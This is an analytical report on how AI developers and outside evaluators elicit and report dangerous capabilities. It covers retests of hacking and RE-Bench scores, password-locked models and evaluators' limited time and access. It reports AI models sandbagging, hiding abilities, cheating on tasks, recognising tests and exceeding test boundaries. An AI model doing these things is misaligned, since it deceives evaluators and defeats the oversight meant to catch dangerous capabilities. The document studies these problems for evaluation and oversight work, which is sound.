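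- Amazon's would have to list everything the testers tried, since its framework names no techniques for readers to check.

### Which details could developers safely publish?

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards in a test may also work for an attacker, and a detailed account of what improved a model's answers about pathogens could help people who want to cause harm. Scaffolding and fine-tuning methods can also be commercially valuable. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory.

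Writing a fuller report also takes time from people who may already be short of it. Staufer and colleagues note that this could especially burden small organisations. STREAM is designed to limit the extra work by asking only for information that a careful tester would already have.

STREAM also suggests ways to protect sensitive material. A developer can black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question, and publishing a single question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. The developer can also give the most sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the model report that the elicitation followed good practice. A developer that does this loses no marks under STREAM for leaving those details out.

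The value of such a confirmation depends on how independent the person or group giving it is. Staufer and colleagues found that only three of the 20 reports they examined had any information on how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even that information was mostly about participants in human comparison tests rather than the main evaluators.

Disclosing many facts about elicitation carries few of these risks. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that testers made ten attempts at each task, used a near-final checkpoint or worked for six weeks. A competitor might learn a little about a company's costs from its total computing budget, but not much from the token cap on one test. A developer can disclose that it fine-tuned a model to be better at biology without giving away its training data. If the testers used a publicly available scaffold,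 they only need to name it.

OpenAI has already published some of these facts about Astra, which makes it harder for other developers to argue that all of them are too sensitive to release. The case for secrecy is strongest for working jailbreaks, the exact prompts and data for dangerous tasks, and most of the test questions.

A reader of the AI Lab Watch post doubted that companies would volunteer information that made them look bad, but thought outsiders could still catch some exaggeration by testing the public models themselves. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on released models, but they usually have no access to a company's private tests or to a helpful-only version of the model. For those, they depend on what the company reports.

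To judge the elicitation behind a test result, a reader needs to know:

- which version the developer tested, and how it differed from the released one
- which safeguards were active, how many questions the model refused, and how the testers scored those refusals
- whether the developer fine-tuned the model, and whether this was to stop refusals or to make it better at the dangerous task
- which tools and scaffolding the model had, and whether customers or attackers could get better ones
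- how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether the score is an average, the best attempt or the share of tasks solved at least once
- the cap on tokens or time, and how many of the failed runs reached it
- how long the testers spent on elicitation, and whether anyone read the records of failed runs
- how much the score changed when the testers tried harder
- what score would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether it decided this before the test
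- what later change, such as better scaffolding or access to fine-tuning, would require a new test.

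## How much can extra effort raise a score, and when is it enough?

Better elicitation does not explain all the higher scores in the three cases from the AI Lab Watch post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Outside researchers used better elicitation to get a much higher score from a model on Meta's hacking test, while Google's score rose mainly because it changed how it counted attempts. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores could have either cause, or both.

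| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score | What differed | Effect on a threshold decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow tasks in Meta's hacking test | OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 1.00 | Tools, room to reason, ten attempts | None, since Meta's paper linked the test to no such decision |
| Four RE-Bench tasks | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Unclear | None known |
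| RE-Bench | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 0.15 | 0.73 | The method of scoring | None, since Google kept its verdict |

### Meta's hacking test

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of small programs with security flaws. A generator wrote most of them at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tasks, a program copies the user's input into a space too small to hold it. The model had to find an input long enough to overflow that space and change a number stored nearby. It earned half a point for changing the number and a full point for changing it to a value in the right range.

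GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current language models "aren't likely to disrupt" hacking or defence against it.

Meta's researchers had shown each model the source code and asked for a single answer, with no reasoning allowed. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this unrealistically hard, because people who do this work form a guess, run the program and try again. They gave the models a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. They also re-ran Meta's original set-up with more attempts, which makes it possible to separate the two changes for GPT-4 Turbo:

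| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, no tools or reasoning | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Tools and room to reason | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tools and reasoning account for most of the rise in score. Extra attempts alone produced only solutions worth half a point, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores from that approach to level off at around 0.50.

They also noticed that Meta's prompt never mentioned the need to exploit a flaw. When they added one sentence explaining this, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts. Tools barely raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score over twenty attempts, from 0.19 to 0.21, although the missing sentence may also have limited its score. The gain from a method therefore depends on the model, so a developer can't measure it once and apply the same correction to its next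 release.

On a second group of tasks, involving more advanced memory errors, part of the improvement did not come from elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand added software that detects crashes more reliably. With tools and twenty attempts, the score reached 0.76. They then found that some tasks had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and the score fell to 0.55 after they removed that solution.

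Meta's low scores were poor evidence that these models posed little danger, but Meta may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought such systems needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers. In October 2024, a successor to their system found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024).

Glazunov and Brand raised an OpenAI model's score on Meta's test from 5% to 100%, but they did not re-run any of Meta's own models. Nobody has shown that Meta cleared a model for release because of these scores. Meta used similar small exploitation challenges again in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024).

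### RE-Bench: better elicitation or different scoring?

Each task in RE-Bench would take a skilled person several hours. The agent starts with a valid but poor solution, which scores 0, and an expert's reference solution scores 1. If the starting program takes 100 seconds, the expert's takes 20 and the agent's takes 60, the agent has made half of the expert's improvement and scores 0.5.

Google's score change is the easier of the two RE-Bench cases to explain. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the AI Lab Watch post. In its updated May 2025 model card, Google gave 0.73 and wrote that it had recalculated its results "using METR's methodology", which divides a fixed time budget among several runs and keeps the best result. Google described no new tools or prompts, so the increase seems to come from the scoring.

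Counting the best run is still a fair way to measure what the model can do on RE-Bench. On most of the tasks, the agent can see its own score, so a user could run it many times and keep the best answer. On the one task where the score is hidden, Google later used the average instead.

The new score did not change Google's conclusion that the model was below its thresholds for AI research. Parts of the card were inconsistent with the new score. Google still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, and argued that its "poor median performance" meant it probably couldn't speed up much of the research process. This argument is weak if researchers can run an agent many times and discard the failures.

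Google explained its reasoning better that June. The model's best runs had scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, but Google had set its alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI systems to master short, self-contained tasks like these early. That reason is sensible, but it also made the verdict depend heavily on the threshold, and the May card gave no figure for it.

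The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores is harder to explain. Anthropic ran modified versions of four tasks, reported an average score, and said the results weren't comparable because of "internal infrastructural differences". In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the agents had eight hours per task. If METR also used a long time budget and kept the best runs when it scored Sonnet 3.6, some of the gap comes from time and scoring. The rest could come from better scaffolding. Anthropic could have settled this by running its agent under METR's rules.

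Anthropic's threshold decision did not depend on RE-Bench. To rule out the relevant research ability, Anthropic said it used the software problems described earlier, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23% against a threshold of 50%. METR's RE-Bench score for Sonnet 3.6 was about 2.4 times Anthropic's, and the same proportional gain on the software problems would have raised 23% to about 56%. There is no evidence that such a gain was possible, since the two tests differ a lot. But the calculation shows why an unexplained gap on one test matters for other tests that the same team runs with similar tools.

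### What do controlled experiments add?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides more systematic evidence than these three cases. It reviews ways to improve a finished model through prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. It compares these methods by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

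Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. By that measure, testers who missed one typical method in 2023 could have used up most of Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Modern models already reason at length and use tools, so the same methods may add less now. The review may also overstate the gains, because it drew on published results rather than new experiments, and researchers tend to publish the methods that work.

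In another kind of experiment, researchers hide an ability in a model, so they know it is there, and see which methods recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) did this by training models to imitate a weak model on ordinary prompts and a strong one on prompts containing a password. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Training prompts that called for weak answers had either no password or a wrong one, so that the model learned to give strong answers only when it saw the right one.

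To a tester without the password, the model looks weak. Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden ability, often with only a few good examples. It was less reliable without good examples, which testers may be unable to provide once a model can do things they can't.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose hidden ability was made harder to reach. Prompting still recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. This is a reason to doubt claims that a model lacks an ability when they rest on prompting alone, even if the company keeps the model's weights private.

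### How far does more computing power raise a score?

Glazunov and Brand also tested the effect of giving a model more attempts or longer ones. On their original version of the advanced memory tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 60% in twenty attempts of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the number of attempts raised this to 68%, while doubling the length of each attempt raised it to 76%. Both changes allow up to twice as many steps in total, so longer attempts were the better use of the extra steps here. This fits what McFadyen and colleagues later found for tasks in a persistent environment.

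Longer reasoning doesn't help on every task. In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different amounts of reasoning on four sets of laboratory-biology questions. Scores improved only on the set about finding errors in protocols. Experts who graded the model's answers about biological weapons noticed that extended thinking often didn't seem to improve them. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, though a search tool might.

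Extra effort has raised scores much more on hacking tasks. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, models got up to 59% further, and the institute saw no sign of levelling off. A single score at a fixed budget is therefore a weak basis for ruling out hacking ability. Testers need results at several budgets, including one close to what a serious attacker could afford.

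### What would show that the effort was sufficient?

One sign that testers have made enough effort is that more effort stops raising the score. This is useful evidence, but only about the methods they tried. On the corrected version of the advanced memory tasks, GPT-4 Turbo without tools scored 0.32 after ten attempts and 0.32 after twenty. With tools, it scored 0.55 after twenty attempts, so 0.32 was not the model's limit. Testers should trust a plateau only if they have tried different kinds of help as well as more of the same kind.

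A long run of failures can also look more conclusive than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 trials on each of 11 challenges that tested whether it could understand and change its own situation, and it failed every trial on eight of them. A model with a 5.8% chance of success per attempt would fail 50 times in a row about once in twenty, yet it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 attempts. The result therefore rules out a high success rate under those conditions, but not a low one that a persistent user could exploit.

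Agreement between independent teams can help too, if each team chooses its own methods. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's procedure, they got 0.02 on the buffer overflow tasks, close to Meta's 0.05, and the same 0.16 on the advanced ones. Both teams' scores were far below what the model could do. Repeating a test confirms that the first team recorded its result correctly, but to find out whether that team missed something, the second has to start from the task and build its own prompts and scaffolding.

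Few outside evaluators get enough time for that. Even METR, which specialises in this work, wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of OpenAI's o1-preview. Teams may also share blind spots if they all use the same public scaffolds.

Before relying on their methods, testers could try them on a model with a known hidden ability. If the methods can't recover it, a low score on the real model means little. Success is harder to interpret, because the hidden ability may have been easy to find. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) criticizes earlier password-locked models for this weakness, since prompting or further training easily recovered their abilities. It describes test models trained in stages to resist both. Researchers also have to show that the ability is still there, because training a model to hide an ability can destroy it.

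Fine-tuning may also teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. This is a serious problem for research on hidden abilities, which has to tell the two apart. It matters less for a rule-out claim about misuse, because if a small amount of training gives the model a dangerous ability, an attacker with access to the weights may be able to train it in the same way.

The last option is to leave a margin for what the testers will miss. Google sets its alert thresholds well below the levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay under the dangerous level. Google's description of this assumption mentions newer models but not better methods applied to the existing one. Yet in the same card, Google noted that Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on hacking challenges had risen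 significantly since it first reported them, probably because of better post-training and scaffolding.

The retests show how large a margin might have to be. Google's recalculated score was nearly five times the old one. To allow for an equal change, a developer that considered a score of 50% dangerous would have to set its alert threshold at 10%. GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt score on the buffer overflow tasks rose about 35-fold with tools. Allowing for that would lower the threshold to 1.4%, which almost any model with some hacking skill would reach. A margin works best for the smaller gains that remain after testers have used good methods, and it can't make up for leaving out the debugger.

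### What if the model is holding back?

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test, or has some reason to appear weak, could score below its ability even with good tools. Developers have started to check for this. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of one such check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Another Claude model read 1,000 randomly chosen records from the dangerous-capability tests, looking for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that the tested model was considering either.

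Such a check will catch a model that writes down what it is doing. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it. Mowshowitz expected this to stop being true "exactly when we get into big trouble".

Earlier results from Anthropic support the doubt. In 2025, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with clues to the answer and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the clues. On average, it acknowledged them 30% of the time on one set of questions and 19% on a harder set. Anthropic said this doesn't make the model deceptive, but concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough to establish that it is safe.

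Further training is more promising because it can change a model's behaviour even if nobody has noticed the underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a team of testers examine models that other researchers had trained to underperform, and reported positive results from further training. It also warned that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back because of its own goals or something it worked out during the test. The exercise used ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often the methods would work. Some of the most promising detection methods came only after the game, when the testers already knew which models were holding back.

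A model that consistently underperformed could also show the other signs of sufficient effort, because its scores would level off and independent teams would agree on them. A margin based on how much elicitation had raised the scores of earlier, cooperative models might be far too small for such a model.

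## How much time and access do outside evaluators get?

To catch a developer's weak elicitation, an outside evaluator needs both time to build its own prompts and scaffolding and access to a version of the model that shows its full ability. METR once hoped that a small, experienced team could elicit a model properly within a month. In the two pre-release evaluations with the clearest public dates, METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

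Outside evaluators' access to models has improved more than the time they get. Some evaluators can now read a model's private reasoning, and some test a version without safeguards. But neither of METR's two most detailed published lists of access includes permission to fine-tune the model.

### The early tests

METR began by testing GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to call that work an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release decision, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

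o1-preview's scores rose substantially after METR made a few changes to its scaffolding. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when time ran out, and because METR was still finding easy improvements in its last days of testing, it could not know how many more there were. Based on the scores it had, METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini were no more capable than the best public model it had tested, but it would not put an upper limit on their abilities.

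Government testers worked under similar limits. In October 2024, UK AISI and US AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet during what they called a "limited period" before its release. (US AISI was the American government's testing centre, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) US AISI (2024) published the technical report four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and included some details that developers often leave out, such as how many messages the agent used before it submitted an answer. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their o1 results as preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time".

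METR's own account of o1 and the upgraded Sonnet is dated January 31, 2025. By then customers had been using Sonnet for three months and o1 for eight weeks. METR had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one customers were using.

The complaint about time was clearest in April 2025. METR had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its internal testing.

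### Why does testing take more than a day?

METR already has a large set of tasks, so it might seem that it could plug in a new model and read off the score. The dated log that METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, gives a good idea of why this doesn't work:

- **November 4:** METR receives an early checkpoint.
- **November 5:** It gets a connection that displays the model's reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions about the model.
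- **November 7:** A second checkpoint arrives.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answers the most important questions.
- **November 11:** METR learns that the second checkpoint is the final one.
- **November 12:** It learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally repeat its tests.
- **November 14:** METR gives OpenAI a draft report.

METR had some version of the model for ten days before it handed over a draft, but only two of those days were left when it received the bug notice and learned that it should start again. It collected its main results after that notice. It published the final report on November 19, so it may have had time for a few more runs after the draft.

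The early checkpoint was still useful, because METR used it to look for spurious failures. These are failures that come from a fault in the test or the set-up and not from a limit of the model. METR's staff read many of the failed runs by hand and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Without those tasks, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time.)

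The change did not affect METR's conclusion, because both figures were far below the level METR considered dangerous. A similar change would matter more near a threshold. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 30 of its 60 failures are spurious and would become passes if repaired. A team with time to repair only ten of those 30 would report a score of 50%, while a team that repaired all of them would report 70%. If the threshold is 60%, only the second team would find that the model exceeds it.

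Scaffolding takes longer to get right, because nobody knows in advance what will suit a new model. METR tried the Codex scaffold, which OpenAI makes for its own coding models, and got an estimated time horizon of less than an hour, much shorter than with METR's own scaffold. Automatic compaction, which condenses earlier work when a run gets long, also seemed to do slightly worse. These comparisons were only preliminary, because METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks as its main tests. The following year, however, OpenAI reported that compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on the simulated networks it uses to test hacking.

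Evaluators may also have to adapt their setup to the connection a developer provides. OpenAI's connection did not let METR request several candidate answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each step. METR therefore raised the cap to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used, and found that the model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million.

Each repair requires new runs, which someone also has to check. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon by about an hour.

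This last check shows that a rushed evaluation can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. The model looks stronger if the team doesn't search for cheating, and weaker if it doesn't search for broken tasks. Evaluators have to do both checks in the same few days.

More staff would help with reading records, but would help less with steps that must happen in order, because a team has to see a failure before it can repair it and finish the repair before it can rerun the task. AI models may shorten some of these steps. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to build a custom scaffold for its attacks, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

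Outside evaluators sometimes spend little time on elicitation even when developers impose no deadline. In 2025, METR tested several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, spending roughly one working day on elicitation for each. The developers were not involved and the models were already public, so METR had no release date to meet. It acknowledged that other scaffolds might have brought out much more capability.

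### What evaluators can see now

Access improved most with GPT-5 in August 2025. Since then, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, read its models' reasoning. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of this reasoning helped it decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

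METR also began to ask OpenAI for written assurances. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Sharing these can make up for some of the missing time, because a developer has worked with its model for much longer than any evaluator. But METR assumed that the statements were true and did not verify them. And if OpenAI's own elicitation was poor, it could have honestly given the last assurance without having anything useful to share.

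METR's access to reasoning was also limited. It examined 81 records with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mostly from side tests, and hoped to read the reasoning in all of its main tests in future. The connection that displayed reasoning also lacked "zero data retention", which means the developer keeps no copy of what the evaluator sends. METR did not explain how this affected its work, but an evaluator has good reason not to send secret test tasks through a connection that records them.

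METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes broader access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about the models' abilities and how their staff used AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means to start running small operations without permission, but not to make those operations hard to shut down.

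The exercise covered internal models and did not depend on a launch, so METR did not have to finish before the companies' release dates. However, METR had only four weeks to assess models from four companies.

In June 2026, METR (2026) had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but could not reliably measure its time horizon. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards, raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its scaffold. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Its time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours with those runs discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it had to base that judgment on the long-term trend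 and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Reading a model's reasoning can also change how an evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead OpenAI to remove knowledge from the model or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but it may have done so because it suspected a test. In 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained clear signs of that suspicion, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have been less aware of tests or may only have written about them less, and evaluators can't tell which by reading its reasoning.

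The table lists the terms of these evaluations and of the SecureBio evaluation described earlier. A dash means that the detail is missing from the public accounts used here, so the evaluator may still have had the time or access in question.

| Date | Evaluator | Model | Time | Version | Reasoning visible | Refusals removed | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | METR | OpenAI's o1-preview | About ten days | – | – | – | No confident upper limit |
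| Oct 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Limited period" | Before release | – | – | – |
| Dec 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | OpenAI's o1 | – | Before release | – | – | Partial, preliminary results |
| Apr 2025 | METR | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | "Relatively short" | – | – | – | Higher scores expected with more effort |
| Aug 2025 | METR | OpenAI's GPT-5 | – | – | Yes | – | More confidence that the model was not holding back |
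| Nov 2025 | METR | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Ten days to first draft, two after bug notice | Early and final checkpoints | In some tests | – | Conclusion unchanged by further checks |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | METR | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Four-week window | Most capable internal models | Yes | – | No important redactions except where noted |
| By May 2026 | Apollo Research | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | – | – | Yes | – | Good result harder to interpret |
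| Jun 2026 | METR | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Final checkpoint | Yes | Apparently | No robust measurement, because of cheating |
| Nov 2026 | SecureBio | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Last versions 11 days before release | Variants of one checkpoint | – | Yes | Abilities separable from safeguards |

The table has no column for fine-tuning because none of these accounts mentions an evaluator fine-tuning the model. METR's fairly detailed lists of the access it received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol do not include it. This is a serious gap, because fine-tuning is one of the few checks for hidden underperformance.

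The closest substitute so far for fine-tuning by outside evaluators is a review of the developer's own fine-tuning. When OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible, it asked outside experts to examine its methods over several weeks. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such work. This is a fair reason not to expect every evaluator to run large-scale training, but a weaker reason to rule out small-scale fine-tuning, which is sometimes enough to reveal a hidden ability.

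The most recent releases add little information about how much time evaluators get. The latest evaluation report listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* covers Claude Opus 5.5, which METR tested before its release in September 2026. The list includes 12 reports on work with developers, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It has none on GPT-6 Astra or on any model from Google, Meta or xAI. METR may have tested some of these models without publishing a separate report, since some of its results appear only in developers' system cards.

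### Why do developers limit access?

Security is the strongest reason to limit outside evaluators' access. A model without safeguards is more dangerous in the wrong hands than the public version, and attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information.

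The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a hacking test. Some hacking tests deliberately use models with lowered safeguards. These risks support strict rules for hacking tests, but they aren't a good reason to leave the tests to developers, because Anthropic's own tests let Claude models break into real systems in the same year. The sensible response is to secure the test environment, whoever runs the test.

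OpenAI gives outside evaluators only public or production-ready models by default. It offers versions without refusals, or private information, when it decides the evaluation needs them. When an evaluation is meant to rule out dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, evaluators should get a version without refusals by default.

Developers often keep improving a model until shortly before launch, so they can give evaluators the finished version for a few days or an unfinished one for longer. OpenAI did both with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This was a reasonable compromise because METR could use the early version to find faults in its tests and the later one to get the final score, but it didn't solve the problem of the bug. A developer that discovers a fault a week before launch can delay the release or accept a rushed evaluation.

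Developers may also expect less from outside evaluators than the evaluators themselves do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and claims, add independent methods and contribute expertise, "where appropriate". Confirming a score takes much less time than searching for a better method, but it would not have exposed the weak elicitation in Meta's hacking test.

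### Does the need for future access keep evaluators quiet?

In its account of the 2026 exercise, METR admitted that its dependence on strong working relationships with AI companies influenced the exercise's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

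The most important concession was that a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed that it had left. Four companies took part to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth started and left, or whether METR would have found something worse there. One reader of METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

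Contracts restrict evaluators more directly. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the reports as robust oversight.

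Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, evaluators must keep results from a model confidential while that version is unreleased, even if OpenAI has released a related one. They can freely publish tests of the public model, but they need permission to publish tests of an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards. These tests often reveal the most about a model's abilities. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not freely publish a complaint about those terms.

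Evaluators, too, keep some details secret. METR (2026) puts the developer's name and the timelines for testing unreleased models in its most restricted category. This protects companies' launch plans, and METR can publish the dates later, as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it partly explains why the table has so few figures for time.

Despite this, METR has published awkward results. It reported that it could not find an upper limit for o1-preview, that it had tested o3 only briefly, and that it had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and tokens. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. For GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been redacted, including the exact wording of some assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed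 that none of it affected the conclusions.

The pressure therefore seems to affect what METR leaves out more than the conclusions it publishes. METR has reasons not to complain, so its reports of having too little time are strong evidence. An evaluator that doesn't mention its time or access may not have had enough.

### What should the minimum be?

Evaluators have started to propose common rules, and governments are working on the question too. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on best practice for outside evaluators in July. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers also covers evaluators'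 time and access, and a later section examines whether anyone can enforce it.

OpenAI's proposals would help readers judge an evaluation after it is over. Its playbook asks evaluators to disclose many of the same details that readers need from developers' own reports, and to explain how they checked for cheating. OpenAI also promises to share specific advice on elicitation, and asks evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex. Codex did so badly on METR's tasks that this baseline is useful only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

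But the playbook sets no minimum number of days. A useful rule would count days from when the evaluator receives a version close enough to the final one, and restart at least part of the count if a bug makes the results unreliable. METR's time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looks five times as long when counted from the first checkpoint as when counted from the bug notice. The right number of days would also depend on the purpose, because an evaluator checking only whether a model fits the existing trend needs less time than one asked to support a rule-out claim close to a threshold.

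Another option is to separate the deepest testing from releases. METR wants to regularly repeat the kind of assessment it ran in early 2026, and lists a second exercise from August to October. It also wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Its staff have spent three weeks inside Anthropic, and another three inside OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents. This work shows that companies can give outsiders several weeks of close access, though the projects didn't measure what a model could do at its best.

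Regular assessments can't fully replace tests before a release, because a company may finish a much stronger model between assessments. But they could make those tests quicker, because an evaluator that has already adapted its scaffolding to the company's internal models and fixed its own broken tasks can spend its time with the release candidate on what is new.

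## Does full elicitation still matter once a model passes the tests?

Outside evaluators need time and access mainly to check a developer's claim that its model hasn't crossed a capability threshold. If the developer makes no such claim and applies safeguards as though the model had crossed it, evaluators have much less to check. Better elicitation might still raise the model's scores, but the safeguards required at a higher score are already in place.

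Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. It released the model with level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had this ability. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

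Such decisions have a drawback, because safeguards against biological misuse also block some legitimate researchers. But they protect the public if a weak test understates what a model can do, at least at that threshold. More elicitation could only have given Anthropic and OpenAI further reason to apply the safeguards they were already applying.

### The "Critical" rating and the British test

OpenAI went further on hacking, moving from a precaution to a firm rating. When it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, it had already stepped up its testing of safeguards and security to suit a model at that level. A model reaches "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.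 OpenAI gave the rating to GPT-6 Astra at its release in September and to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

AISI then published an independent check, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no weak path planted for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that experts recommend for real companies.

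| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
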